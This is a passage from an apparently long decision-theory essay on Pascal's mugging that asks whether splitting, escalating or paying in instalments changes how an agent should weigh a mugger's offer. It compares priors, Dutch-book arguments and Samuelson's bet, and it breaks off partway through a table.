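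An agent with constant absolute risk aversion can ignore other independent gambles when making a choice. Other agents can do the same as an approximation when the stakes are small, though small errors may add up over many choices. Rabin and Weizsäcker found that many people chose badly even when two simple gambles appeared on the same page, so limited foresight can't explain their mistakes.

Another defence of separate evaluation is that people care about news as well as final results. Someone who dreads each piece of bad news might reasonably look at risks one at a time if the results arrive on different days. Rabin and Weizsäcker accept this possibility but point out that it can't excuse mistakes about gambles that are settled together. So it would not justify judging the mugger's offers separately if he promised to deliver all 2,000 rewards tomorrow morning.

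The running total is less useful against a mugger in disguise. He could get his $20 by coming back as 667 different strangers and collecting three cents each time. To stop him, the agent would have to realise that all the strangers were the same man. If they really were 667 people, each with a separate chance of being honest, the agent would have much less reason to treat their promises as a single claim.

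## Does the splitting test single out the proportional prior?

An agent that judges the mugger's offers together can keep almost any prior, so Branwen's argument matters mainly for an agent that judges each offer on its own. His test is that such an agent should accept the whole offer exactly when it would accept the parts. He says that the proportional prior passes and the others fail, but he doesn't do the algebra. The result depends on what he means by a prior that falls "in simple proportion to the offer". He doesn't say whether the prior depends on the reward alone or on how the reward compares with the price.

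### If trust depends on the reward alone

Suppose an offer costs *c* and promises *r*, and the agent gives the promise a probability *p*(*r*) of being kept. The expected payout is *p*(*r*) × *r*. The mugger now divides the offer into *N* equal parts, each with a price of *c*/*N* and a reward of *r*/*N*. The agent gives each part a probability of *p*(*r*/*N*), so the expected payout of all the parts together is

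*N* × *p*(*r*/*N*) × *r*/*N* = *p*(*r*/*N*) × *r*.

The whole and the parts therefore have the same expected payout only if *p*(*r*/*N*) equals *p*(*r*). If that holds for every reward and every *N*, and *p*(*r*) never rises with *r*, the prior must be constant. Given any two rewards, we can divide the larger into equal parts that are each smaller than the smaller reward. Each part has the same probability as the larger reward, and the smaller reward lies between them in size, so it has that probability too.

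Requiring only that decisions match, rather than payouts, doesn't help. If *p*(*r*/*N*) is higher than *p*(*r*), the mugger can set his total price between the two payouts, and the agent will refuse the whole offer but accept every part.

If the prior falls as *r*<sup>−*s*</sup>, splitting the offer into *N* parts multiplies the expected payout by *N*<sup>*s*</sup>, so every size penalty fails the test, including the proportional one. The table uses the earlier offers of $20 for $2,000,000 and one cent for $1,000.

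| Prior | Net value of the $20 offer | Net value of each one-cent offer | Effect of splitting on the total expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 1 in 200,000 | −$10.00 | −0.5 cents | none |
| Slower, 0.01/√*r* | −$5.86 | +31 cents | multiplied by about 45 |
| Proportional, 0.50/*r* | −$19.50 | +49 cents | multiplied by 2,000 |
| Faster, 50/*r*² | −$20.00 | +4 cents | multiplied by 4 million |

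The three agents with a size penalty all refuse the $20 demand and pay the pennies. Only the agent with a constant prior is consistent.

An example in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* shows what goes wrong for the proportional agent. The agent gives the mugger a 1 in 1 quadrillion chance of delivering 10 quadrillion, and a 1 in 100 quadrillion chance of delivering 1,000 quadrillion, so it expects 10 from either deal. At a price of 20, it refuses. But if the mugger divides the offer into three, each part costs 6.67 and the agent expects 10 from each, so it accepts all three. The victim in *Pascal's Muggle* who bargained the price down from $5 to a penny took advantage of the same feature.

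Branwen had thought that slower penalties fail in the opposite direction from faster ones, but they fail in the same direction, only by less.

The proportional agent also can't protect itself by lowering its constant. If it expects half a cent from every deal, the mugger can ask for a quarter of a cent. Branwen used this argument against lowering a prior that falls faster, and it applies here too. The gain from splitting stops growing once the parts are so small that the agent is certain they will be paid, because no probability exceeds 1. But by then the agent will accept any part whose promised payout exceeds its price.

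### If trust depends on the ratio of reward to price

Branwen's constants of 0.9 and 1.1 make most sense as the agent's expected return on each dollar of the price. This suggests a different prior, a function *f*(*m*) of the ratio *m* = *r*/*c*. Branwen's proportional agent has *f*(*m*) = *k*/*m*, where *k* is the constant, so it expects to get back *k* dollars for every dollar it pays.

Splitting divides the price and the reward by the same number and leaves *m* unchanged. An offer of $2,000,000 for $20 and an offer of $1,000 for a cent both pay 100,000 to 1, so the agent gives them the same probability. It accepts either if *m* × *f*(*m*) is more than 1.

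When trust depends on the ratio, the proportional prior therefore passes, but so does every other function of the ratio, so the test can't distinguish between them. An agent that used 1/√*m* or 1/*m*², or trusted the mugger only when the ratio was a multiple of seven, would still treat the whole and the parts alike. When trust depends on the reward alone, the test rules out the proportional prior.

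The splitting test does give the agent a reason to use a prior that depends only on the ratio of reward to price. Suppose the prior may depend on the reward and the price in any way, but the agent must expect the same total payout however the mugger divides his offer. Then dividing both amounts by any whole number must leave the prior unchanged. So must multiplying them by any whole number, since the original offer is then one part of the larger one. Multiplying both amounts by any fraction therefore leaves the prior unchanged, and if the prior is continuous, it depends only on the ratio.

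### What escalation adds

To choose among the functions of the ratio, we need to consider the mugger's other tactic, which is to keep his price fixed and raise his promise, so that *m* grows. An agent with a prior of 0.01/√*m* refuses at first but accepts any offer above 10,000 to 1. To refuse every offer, the agent must keep *m* × *f*(*m*) from ever exceeding 1, so its prior must never be higher than 1/*m*.

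An online discussion, *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, shows why this limit has to involve the price. One participant proposed the anti-mugging axiom mentioned earlier, which says that, whatever the agent knows, the product of an event's probability and its utility must have an upper limit. Someone later asked what the limit should be. If it is worth 20 happy years of life, a mugger can take nearly everything the agent has, but if it is much lower, the agent probably won't save for retirement. Setting the limit for each deal at its price prevents the mugger from charging anything, whereas a single limit for all deals lets him charge any amount below it.

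These two requirements are enough to rebuild Branwen's argument. The agent should expect the same total however the mugger divides his offer, so its prior should depend on the ratio. It should also refuse a mugger who offers no evidence, however much he promises, so its prior should never exceed 1/*m*. A proportional prior with a constant of 1 or less satisfies both requirements. No power of *m* that falls more slowly does, because even with a prior of 1/*m*<sup>0.99</sup> the mugger wins if he promises enough.

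But faster priors satisfy both requirements too, so the argument still needs a reason to stop at the proportional one. The best reason is how the agent responds to evidence. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds that the mugger is honest by *L*, the number of times likelier that evidence is if he is honest than if he is lying. When the prior is tiny, this multiplies the probability by about *L* as well, so the agent pays if

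*L* × *m* × *f*(*m*) > 1.

With a proportional prior, *m* cancels out, and the agent needs *L* to be more than 1/*k* whatever the mugger promises. With a prior of *k*/*m*², it needs *L* to be more than *m*/*k*. If *k* is 0.9, a mugger who offers 100,000 to 1 must provide evidence of about 111,000 to 1, and if he promises a million times as much, he needs a million times as much evidence. Even a mugger with real magical powers would make his offer harder to accept by promising more. Among priors that are a constant times a power of *m*, only the proportional prior requires the same evidence for every size of promise.

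The leverage penalty has the same effect. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the victim who pays after the sky opens would have valued the offer just as highly if the mugger had promised 3^^^4 lives instead of 3^^^3.

Some people would prefer a prior whose probabilities fall faster as the payout grows. The participant who proposed the anti-mugging axiom later suggested strengthening it, so that probability times utility must shrink towards zero as the utility grows without limit. The proportional prior fails this condition, because its expected payout stays constant however large the promise is. But an agent that satisfied the condition would ignore any given piece of evidence if the promise were large enough. That is a serious drawback to accept for protection from muggers, since a proportional agent with a low constant already refuses all of them until they offer good evidence.

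### What the ratio prior costs

An agent with this prior trusts the mugger more when he asks for more money. Suppose its constant is 0.9 and the promise is $2,000,000. If the mugger asks for $20, the agent thinks he has about a 1 in 111,000 chance of keeping his word. That chance rises to 1 in 1,111 if he asks for $2,000, and to 45% if he asks for $1,000,000.

This is less absurd than it looks, because the ratio measures how much a deal seems too good to be true. A stranger selling a good car for $20 is more suspicious than one selling it for $10,000, since an honest seller has costs to cover. But a magician who can create happy days from nothing has no costs, and a swindler gains more from a high price than from a low one.

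The preference for high prices can also lead to a dominated choice. Suppose the mugger provides evidence that doubles his odds, which raises the agent's expected return to about $1.80 on the dollar. He then offers the same promise of $2,000,000 for either $20 or $2,000. The agent expects to gain $16 from the first deal and $1,600 from the second, so it pays $2,000 for something it could have had for $20. To avoid this, it must use one probability for both deals when they depend on the same fact, which means it no longer judges each deal separately by its ratio.

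Another drawback is that an agent with no evidence can never expect to gain by paying. If its prior is 1/*m*, every offer breaks even, and if it is lower, every offer looks like a loss. This is true of offers from honest strangers as well as muggers. The drawback is small in ordinary life because we nearly always have some evidence. For example, a saver knows that banks usually return deposits, and a shopper can see the goods.

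A larger worry is that the agent may need very little evidence before it pays. With a constant of 0.9, anything that raises the odds that the mugger is honest by 12% is enough, and a confident manner might do that. The agent will then pay whatever he asks, because its expected return is the same at every price. A constant of one in a million would be much safer, but neither splitting nor escalation determines how far below 1 the constant should be.

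*Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal's Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* has a better account of when evidence should persuade us. On this account, an agent should refuse the mugger at first but pay the $5 once the sky opens. Before that, anyone could profit by telling the story to people who fall for it. Afterwards, the mugger has put on a display that must have cost him more than $5, so he has little reason to lie for the money. A higher price therefore makes his offer less credible, which is the opposite of its effect under the ratio prior. The same display would be less convincing if he then asked for $5 million, or for a penny a billion times, so the agent should compare the cost of the display with everything he is going to ask for.

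The same essay calls the leverage penalty "a crude hack" and says that larger numbers should still matter when we can check them. Someone who can save 20,000 birds instead of 2,000 should care much more, provided the figures come from sound calculations. A proportional agent can agree only if it treats the calculations as evidence, and as ten times stronger evidence for the larger figure.

Branwen's claim about learning also depends on which of the two priors the agent has. The starting constant limits the agent's losses if trust depends on the reward alone and the agent learns the result of each deal before it considers the next. An agent that expects 50 cents from every deal will never pay more than 50 cents at once. If it halves its constant after each broken promise, it will next pay at most 25 cents, then 12.5, and so on, for a total of less than a dollar. But this agent fails the splitting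 test, and it is no better protected from losses than an agent with a faster prior, which also has a highest expected payout and can halve it in the same way.

If trust depends on the ratio, the agent passes the splitting test, but its constant limits the number of payments, not their size. Neither version of the proportional prior has both advantages Branwen claims for it.

### The constant prior, and the case for paying

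Only the constant prior passes the test on both readings. It is also the easiest to exploit by escalation, but it is not silly to hold. *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* opens with an objection to Baumann's view that the probability should fall as the promise grows. The objection is that the mugger would use the same magic whatever he promised, so what matters is whether he has magic. One participant replied that someone who gave a 1-in-10<sup>30</sup> chance to the mugger keeping any promise he made would still expect him to manage an easy card trick. That is true, but a card trick doesn't require magic. As the promises grow, he can no longer keep them by ordinary means and would need magic.

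This creates a problem for every prior that falls towards zero. If the agent gives any positive probability to the mugger being able and willing to deliver every finite reward, the chance that he keeps a particular promise can't be lower than that probability, however large the promise. Another participant concluded that the agent must give such powers a probability of exactly zero.

A less drastic answer is to treat the promise itself as evidence. Liars can name any sum they like, so perhaps a very large promise is much more likely to come from a liar than from a real magician. But for the probability to fall in proportion to the promise, the ratio of liars to magicians would have to grow as fast as the sums they name, without limit. It is hard to see what could justify such an exact relationship.

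*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that for any certain benefit and any probability, however small, there is a reward so great that having that probability of getting it is better than the certain benefit. Wilkinson's example is a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research that will almost certainly fail but might make infinitely many happy lives possible.

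Most people find this conclusion incredible, but Wilkinson thinks our intuitions about small probabilities deserve little weight. In one study, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether its false-positive rate was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These results show that people handle small probabilities badly, but people may still be right to refuse a chance of one in a quadrillion.

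Wilkinson's more interesting argument uses Scale Independence, a principle close to the splitting test. Under this principle, if one gamble is at least as good as another, it remains so when we multiply every payoff in both by the same positive number. A cent for $1,000 is the $20 offer with both amounts divided by 2,000, so if the probability stays the same, Scale Independence requires the same decision about both.

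Suppose a theory implies that, at some tiny probability, no reward is worth 20 lives. It might still allow us to give up a hundredth of a life for a large enough reward at that probability. Multiplying both sides by 2,000 gives a trade of 20 lives for a reward 2,000 times as large, which the theory forbids. If it allows the first trade, it therefore violates Scale Independence, as an agent with capped utility does.

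The theory could avoid this by forbidding even the slightest sacrifice at that probability. But then, somewhere between that probability and certainty, there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that no reward at the lower one is better than even the smallest reward at the higher one. Otherwise a series of small exchanges, like the devil's in Beckstead and Thomas's story, would lead from certainty down to the long shot. Threshold rules have this kind of sudden drop. Wilkinson finds both results harder to accept than the long shot.

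Another of Wilkinson's arguments concerns the ancient Indus Valley civilisation. Suppose you care about the total value of everything that ever happens, and you are very uncertain how good or bad life was there. If your uncertainty has the right shape, taking the long shot improves your chance of reaching every level of total value, so you should take it even if you would refuse it when considering it alone. But you could spend years excavating and learn exactly how good life there was. If adding a fixed amount of past value to every outcome never changes your preferences, you would then refuse the long shot whatever you found. You would know this before you started digging, yet you would have to accept the long shot until you did the research. An agent with capped utility can escape this, but only because its decision depends on what actually happened in the Indus Valley.

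These are serious objections to thresholds and caps, but they don't show that anyone should pay the mugger. Wilkinson holds the probability fixed and then looks for a large enough reward. An agent with a size penalty assigns a lower probability when the mugger raises his promise, so it could accept everything Wilkinson says about lotteries with known odds and still refuse to pay.

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, reaches a more cautious conclusion. Refusing every such long shot conflicts with three plausible principles: preferences should not run in a circle, a minimal rule against dominated choices, and the possibility that any outcome could be better or worse than it is. Turning this conflict into a positive case for even a weak form of Wilkinson's view requires much more controversial assumptions.

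Wilkinson is also defending a view about moral value, not self-interest. Wilkinson grants that people who live only once have good reason to care how their own lives will turn out, and a chance of one in a quadrillion will almost certainly never do them any good. So the argument offers little support for Bostrom's Pascal, who is buying happy days for himself.

It applies better to someone who hopes to save other people's lives. Wilkinson points out that many people make moral decisions, so if all of them take gambles with high expected value, even the unlikely ones will eventually succeed. This reply is reasonable when the gambles are separate, as with thousands of unrelated research projects. But it doesn't help when everyone pays the same mugger, as Kosonen's point about pooling showed.

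## When many small offers are a different gamble from one large one

Sometimes a mugger who divides his offer changes only its wording. Suppose he promises $1,000 for a cent, 2,000 times over, and will keep every promise if he is a magician and none if he isn't. An agent that thinks there is a 1-in-4-million chance that he is a magician should give that same chance to receiving each $1,000 and to receiving the whole $2,000,000. The whole offer is then worth 50 cents and costs $20, while each small offer is worth a fortieth of a cent and costs a cent, so the agent refuses both. The shape of its prior makes no difference, because every payment depends on whether he is a magician, and that is the only probability the agent has to estimate.

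The mugger in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* announces all his requests at the start, so the agent can judge them as a single large promise. *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, by Kaczmarek, gives a reason to do so by comparing two offers, each made in return for pocket change. In one, a shifty man promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic. In the other, a warlord promises to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Kaczmarek would refuse the first and accept the second, even if they have the same expected value. Snow in Los Angeles is very unlikely but fits everything we believe about the world, whereas the magic could work only if we were badly wrong about how the world works. Kaczmarek thinks an agent may ignore outcomes that would require us to be that wrong.

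Kaczmarek points out that a mugger who keeps raising his promise must eventually claim something fantastic, even if he begins with something that sounds ordinary, because there is a limit to what one person can do. The limit also applies to a mugger who divides his promise. Saving one life for a cent is not a fantastic claim, so an agent that considered each such promise alone could accept a quadrillion of them without noticing that nobody could keep them all.

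### The same odds, but a different gamble

Even if the agent is sure how likely each promise is to be kept, it must also consider how the promises are connected. Suppose each of the 2,000 promises has a 1-in-2,000 chance of being kept, and the agent pays for them all.

| How the promises are connected | Chance of winning anything | Usual prize for a winner |
|---|---|---|
| One fact settles them all | 0.05% | $2,000,000 |
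| Each is independent of the rest | 63% | $1,000 to $3,000 |
| The mugger will keep exactly one | 100% | $1,000 |

The expected return is $1,000 for $20 in every row, so an agent that cares only about expected money is indifferent between the gambles. An agent that is cautious, or that has a threshold or a cap, is not. Only the first row is the whole offer cut into pieces, so an agent can refuse that gamble and accept the one in the third row without being swayed by labels.

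The online essay *Pascal's Mugging and One-shot Problems* describes a casino that charges 10 paperclips to roll a die with a googolplex of sides and pays out 3^^^^3 paperclips if it lands on 1. Someone who wants as many paperclips as possible, and will only ever make this one decision, is practically certain to lose, so the essay recommends refusing. But the chance of at least one win is about 63% after a googolplex of rolls and about 86% after twice as many, so a player who could live that long should play.

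This is a good reason to play a long series of independent games. But paying one mugger repeatedly doesn't make him any more likely to have magic powers, as Kosonen's point about pooling showed.

### When the mugger can pay part of the reward

People who can't pay a debt in full often pay some of it. Suppose the mugger makes a series of $1,000 promises and pays them in order until he runs out of money. Suppose also that the chance he can deliver at least *x* dollars is 0.50/*x*, for any *x* above 50 cents. He will pay promise number *i* only if he can deliver 1,000*i* dollars, which has a probability of 0.50/(1,000*i*), so that promise is worth 0.50/*i* dollars to the agent.

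| Promise | Chance that he pays it | Value for a price of one cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 in 2,000 | 50 cents |
| 2nd | 1 in 4,000 | 25 cents |
| 10th | 1 in 20,000 | 5 cents |
| 49th | 1 in 98,000 | 1.02 cents |
| 50th | 1 in 100,000 | 1 cent |
| 51st | 1 in 102,000 | 0.98 cents |
| 2,000th | 1 in 4 million | 0.025 cents |

The agent expects to gain on the first 49 promises and break even on the 50th, and it refuses from the 51st on. For the first 49 it pays 49 cents in total and expects to receive about $2.24. It refuses to pay $20 for a single promise of $2,000,000 or nothing, because that promise has an expected value of only 50 cents. Much like the agent Branwen criticises, it accepts some small offers and refuses the large one, but all its probabilities come from one consistent estimate of what the mugger can pay.

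To accept all 2,000 offers would be a mistake. Together they are worth

0.50 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/2,000) ≈ $4.09,

and they cost $20. An agent that judged each offer as if it were the first would value every one at 50 cents and the whole series at $1,000.

Suppose the mugger makes a single offer that allows part payment. The agent gives him $20 at once, and he hands over as many thousands as he can, up to 2,000. To find the expected payment, we multiply each thousand by the chance that he gets that far and add the results. This is the same sum as before, so the offer is worth $4.09. The agent values it more than the all-or-nothing offer because the mugger may pay part of the reward. The number of times he asks for the money, whether once or 2,000 times, doesn't affect the offer's value.

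Smaller instalments don't help him much either. If he paid whatever he could, down to the last fraction of a cent, the offer would be worth about $8.10, still well below his price.

But part payment gives the mugger a new way to escalate. An agent with a proportional prior values every all-or-nothing promise at 50 cents, so he gains nothing by promising more. If he instead says he will pay as much as he can up to some maximum, each tenfold increase in that maximum adds about $1.15 to the offer's value. Once the maximum reaches about $43 quadrillion, the agent will pay the $20. If the chance of his delivering at least *x* dollars were instead 50/*x*² (or certain, for the first $7 or so), the agent would never expect more than about $14 from him, whatever maximum he named. So part payment gives an agent that judges the total a reason to prefer a prior that falls faster than the proportional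 one, which is the opposite of what Branwen recommends.

### Paying a cent to find out

The due date of each promise can also change the gamble. An agent might think there is a 1-in-200,000 chance that the earlier mugger, who will keep either all his promises or none, is honest. The promised $2,000,000 is then worth $10 in expectation, so the agent refuses to pay $20 for it.

But suppose he has to hand over each $1,000 before he asks for the next cent. The agent can pay one cent and stop if he defaults. If he pays, it knows he is honest and buys the other 1,999 promises, for a total profit of $1,999,980. The expected gain from this plan is about $9.99. The agent should follow it as long as the chance that he is honest is better than about 1 in 200 million, whereas the whole offer requires a chance better than 1 in 100,000.

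An agent can therefore consistently refuse the $20 demand and pay the first penny, because the penny buys a promise and also tests whether the mugger keeps it. *Pascal's Mugging and One-shot Problems* suggests that we can treat any finite series of decisions as a single choice between complete plans. The split offer includes the plan "pay until he defaults", while the whole offer only allows paying everything or nothing. A commenter on the essay agreed that the method works for series of known length, but doubted whether it always works when nobody knows how the series will end.

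A clever swindler might pass the test by keeping his early promises. In this example he would lose money by handing over $1,000, since he could collect at most another $19.99. If he could raise his price later, he might well pay the $1,000, and then the agent would learn less from that first payment.

If no reward is due until the mugger has collected the last cent, the agent can still stop at any point, but it never learns anything that would give it a reason to stop. For example, Bostrom's mugger promises to come back tomorrow, so he could collect all 2,000 cents tonight, before any reward is due.

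### Two cents or two fortunes

These differences in timing matter for Branwen's claim that a proportional agent can lose only a limited amount because it lowers its constant after each default. If the constant starts at 1.1 and falls by 5% each time, it drops to 1.045 after the first default and to about 0.993 after the second, at which point the agent stops paying.

| How the mugger asks | When the rewards fall due | What the agent loses | Its constant afterwards |
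|---|---|---|---|
| One cent at a time | Before the next demand | 2 cents | 0.993 |
| $20 at a time | Before the next demand | $40 | 0.993 |
| $1 million at a time | Before the next demand | $2 million | 0.993 |
| One cent, 2,000 times | After the last demand | $20 | About 3 × 10<sup>−45</sup> |

The agent makes only two payments in the first three rows, but each payment can be tiny or enormous. That limit of two holds only if the agent sees each default before the next demand. In the last row the constant is still 1.1, but the mugger collects 2,000 times.

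Branwen's comparison is also uneven because the agents learn at different times. The agent with the faster penalty pays for all 100 billion tiny offers before it learns anything, whereas the proportional agent learns from each mugging in turn. If the proportional agent also had to wait until the end to learn, it would pay for every offer too.

The table also shows a problem with splitting itself. An agent that loses $20 in a single default lowers its constant to 1.045 and will pay again, but one that loses the same $20 to the same man in 2,000 defaults in one morning ends up trusting almost nobody. If a single fact determines whether all the promises are kept, the agent learns nothing from the second default that it didn't learn from the first. So a rule that cuts the constant by 5% for every broken promise makes the agent's later decisions depend on how the mugger divided the sum, which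 is what Branwen wanted to avoid.

An agent that updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule avoids this problem. If an honest mugger would never default, one default proves that this mugger is dishonest, and 2,000 simultaneous defaults add no further evidence. If he might be honest but short of money, the agent can infer from a default on the tenth promise that he won't pay the eleventh either.

### One mugger after another

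The same kind of learning can help an agent that meets many different muggers. In the 2010 forum discussion of Branwen's argument, one participant said that real situations are much more like a series of muggings than a single one, and that people who consider only the single case will make bad decisions. Over a lifetime, false threats would far outnumber real ones. An agent that gave all its money to the first mugger without checking his story would have nothing left for a real one. The sensible policy is to investigate, and a mugger with real powers would have every reason to help the agent verify them.

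Another participant replied that solving the repeated problem does not solve the single one, and that nobody should switch on an AI that would give in to a mugger it met only once, however well it handled a series of them. That seems right in theory, since an agent might meet only one mugger, or might have no way to investigate his claim before deciding.

The argument about saving money for later is also weaker against small demands. An agent that starts with $20 and pays one cent still has $19.99 for the next mugger. It has to count the 1,999 requests that will follow to see that paying the first cent endangers its savings.

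Accepting many small offers may be right, though, when they come from different muggers. Suppose 2,000 strangers each promise $1,000 for a cent, and each has an independent 1-in-2,000 chance of paying. Each offer is worth 50 cents, so the whole series is worth $1,000, whereas the same offers from one man who paid them in order were worth $4.09. An agent that judges each offer on its own therefore gets the right answer here, although it gets the wrong answer with the single mugger.

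In practice, strangers who make the same odd offer are seldom completely independent, because the agent is unsure what such people are like. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that 1 in 1,000 of them pays and an even chance that none of them does. The first offer is again worth 50 cents. Each failure makes it a little more likely that none of them pays, and after about 4,600 failures, when the agent has spent about $46, the next promise is worth less than the cent it costs. The agent can set this limit in advance without choosing an arbitrary percentage to deduct for each default, although the limit still depends on its initial guess about strangers.

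A mugger can also claim to have partners. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, Pascal gives a promise of *x* happy days a chance of 1 in 1,000,000 × (*x* + 1,000) of being kept, and he puts the probability that the mugger will promise *x* days at 1/2<sup>*x*</sup>. That makes the offer worth about two billionths of a day. The mugger's boss then says that for every promise of *x* days, 2<sup>*x*</sup> other muggers are silently promising Pascal the same. The extra muggers cancel the 1/2<sup>*x*</sup>, and the value of the offer grows without limit.

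Pascal tries to escape by replacing *x* with 2<sup>*x*</sup> in his formula. The mugger calls this ad hoc, and Pascal more or less admits it. He had a better defense. The partners all work for one boss, whose scheme is just another way to split a large promise into many small ones. Pascal can therefore apply his original formula to their combined promises, a little more than *x* × 2<sup>*x*</sup> days. This gives a probability at least as low as his new formula does, and makes the whole arrangement worth less than a millionth of a day.

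### Muggers who reward a refusal

Hiller and Hasan's own solution, published in the journal *Dialogue*, is the point made earlier that similar rewards might follow if Pascal says no. A stranger in the alley suggests that one of the other muggers might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days because he refused. Pascal had ignored this possibility only because nobody had mentioned it.

*Does this solve Pascal’s Muggings?*, a forum post, proposes much the same test, with an unseen "anti-mugger" who rewards people for refusing. One objection in the comments is that opposite possibilities don't automatically balance. An armed robber might secretly intend to shoot only the people who hand over their wallets, but most of us would still hand ours over, because we think he is more likely to shoot if we don't.

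Another objection, which Yudkowsky had already raised in 2007, is that the balance has to be almost perfect. Rival gods who offer infinite rewards may cancel out, since one can argue that all the infinities are the same size. With a finite stake as large as 3^^^^3 lives, even a minute difference between the two probabilities would outweigh everything else. A commenter on the anti-mugger post argued that there will always be such a difference, because some philosophers hold that someone's saying a thing is itself a reason to believe it. Even if these philosophers are almost certainly wrong, the agent can't be certain of that, so it should trust the mugger who is speaking slightly more than the one it has made up.

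Hiller and Hasan have a good answer to the point about testimony. A being who could create quadrillions of happy days would hardly need to ask for a wallet in an alley, but an ordinary swindler would. The request is more likely if the man is a fraud, so hearing it should lower Pascal's trust. This removes the mugger's supposed advantage, but it doesn't show that the remote rewards for paying and for refusing are equal. Hiller and Hasan's stranger admits that if the rewards for paying were greater overall, perhaps Pascal should pay.

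How much an imperfect balance matters depends on the size of the promise. Let *p* be the chance of receiving a reward *R* after paying, and *q* the chance of receiving the same reward after refusing. Paying a price *c* is worthwhile if

(*p* − *q*) × *R* > *c*.

If the mugger offers $2,000,000 for $20, paying is worthwhile only if *p* exceeds *q* by more than 1 in 100,000, so the agent can refuse without knowing that the two are exactly equal. If he offers 3^^^^3 lives, almost any excess of *p* over *q* would be enough to justify paying. Dividing either offer doesn't help him as long as *p* − *q* stays the same, because the price and the reward shrink in the same proportion.

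The mugger may do better by raising his promise. One commenter on the anti-mugger post answered that if such rewards are possible, there are probably better ways to get them than handing a wallet to a stranger, so a person who pays gives up more as the promise grows. Another replied that the mugger can always name a figure large enough to beat the alternatives. Which commenter is right depends on whether the possible rewards for refusing grow with the promise, and neither had evidence about what unseen muggers might offer.

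Near the end of the dialogue, the mugger says that he might be about to knock Pascal out, and that one can divide this danger among quadrillions of instants, each with a vanishingly small chance. He asks why Pascal should step back if he ignores remote possibilities. The stranger answers that stepping back makes the blow less likely at every one of those instants, and that Pascal faces no equally likely set of blows if he moves. Hiller and Hasan let an agent ignore a possibility, whatever its probability, because it has a counterpart on the other side. Dividing a danger more finely doesn't create a counterpart, so Parfit's nuclear engineers would still have to worry about every component.

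## Whether accepting every part commits one to the whole

Suppose the small offers add up to the large one, because a single fact determines whether each of the mugger's promises is true. Suppose also that an agent finds each one-cent demand acceptable on its own. Branwen's objection depends on the assumption that the agent has then committed itself to the $20 deal. This assumption is aggregation invariance again, and philosophers have argued for decades about a version of it for bets.

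### The package principle

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. Many philosophers use Dutch books to argue that our degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Suppose a woman thinks that a die has a 20% chance of landing on 5 and a 20% chance of landing on 6, but only a 30% chance of landing on one or the other. A bookmaker sells her a ticket that pays $1 on a 5 and another that pays $1 on a 6, for 20 cents each. He then buys a ticket from her for 30 cents that pays $1 on either number. She owes him whatever she wins, so she ends up 10 cents poorer however the die lands.

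The trap works only if, being willing to accept each of the three bets alone, she also accepts them all together. This assumes that a collection of bets is worth the sum of what each is worth alone, which Hájek calls the package principle in *Dutch Book Arguments*. The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that the value of a bet can depend on what else one holds. Once the woman owns the ticket on 5, she might pay only 10 cents for the ticket on 6, since she values the pair at 30 cents. She then breaks even, although her beliefs still violate the laws of probability.

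Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, argues that the Dutch book argument needs more than consistency. The two tickets together pay the same amounts in the same circumstances as a single ticket on "5 or 6", so valuing the pair and the single ticket differently would mean giving one thing two values. Frank Ramsey, who introduced the Dutch book argument in 1926, thought it absurd for a choice to depend on the form in which someone offers the options. Avoiding that absurdity requires only description invariance, which means valuing the same option equally however it is described. To guarantee that the woman loses money, the bookmaker also needs her separate prices for the two tickets to add up to her price for the pair, which consistency alone doesn't require.

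In one of Armendt's examples, you have $2, the bus home costs $1, and a cab costs $6. You would risk $1 on a die landing on 6 for the chance of a cab ride, and you would bet on a 5 just as readily. But you wouldn't make both bets, because two times out of three you would lose both dollars and have to walk. Your last dollar is worth far more to you than the one before it. Hájek notes that the opposite can also happen, since two prizes that are each too small to buy a bus ticket may be worth little separately but a lot together.

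The agent in the mugging can't give these reasons, because we assumed that every dollar is worth the same to it. Armendt also thinks that people who reject the package principle usually have to reject something else. If two losses together are more than twice as bad as one, doubling the stake on a single bet should also make it less attractive, so the odds a person accepts will depend on the stakes. Armendt replies that the importance of a matter may make us choose more cautiously, but it doesn't change how likely we think something is. An agent with a size penalty seems to break this rule, since it trusts the mugger less when he promises more. Its best defence is that the size of the promise is evidence of how trustworthy the mugger is.

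Another of Hájek's examples suits this defence. A man is confident that Labour will win the next election and that his wife is in a good mood. She hates him betting on politics, so once he bets on Labour he becomes less confident about her mood. Similarly, each promise the mugger makes may reduce the agent's confidence in all the others. An offer of $1,000 for a cent can then be a good deal on its own but a bad one if the mugger has already made three like it.

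### Samuelson's colleague

People can also refuse a part and accept the whole. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson recalls offering some colleagues a bet. They could call a coin toss, winning $200 if they were right and losing $100 if they were wrong. One colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would gladly make a hundred such bets. The hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000, and he would lose money only if he won 33 or fewer, which has about a 1 in 2,300 chance of happening.

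Samuelson thought his colleague had made a mistake, and proved a theorem to show it. If someone who maximises expected utility would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to, that person should refuse a series of any length. Whatever happens in the first 99 tosses, the person would rather skip the hundredth, so 99 bets are better than 100. For the same reason, 98 are better than 99, and so on down to none. The small chance of losing money overall doesn't justify accepting the series, because the loss could be as large as $10,000.

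The colleague seems to have cared mainly about his chance of coming out ahead. Samuelson points out that anyone who judged bets only by that chance would accept a 51% chance of winning $1 million against a 49% chance of losing $1 million, which few people would do. The colleague didn't follow this rule consistently either, since he turned down a series of two tosses that gave him a 75% chance of coming out ahead.

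But the theorem applies only to someone who would refuse the bet at every level of wealth, and the colleague may not have been such a person. Suppose he counts each dollar above his present wealth as a gain of one unit, and each dollar below it as a loss of 3.5 units.

| Number of tosses | Expected gain in dollars | Expected gain in units | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | −75 | refuse |
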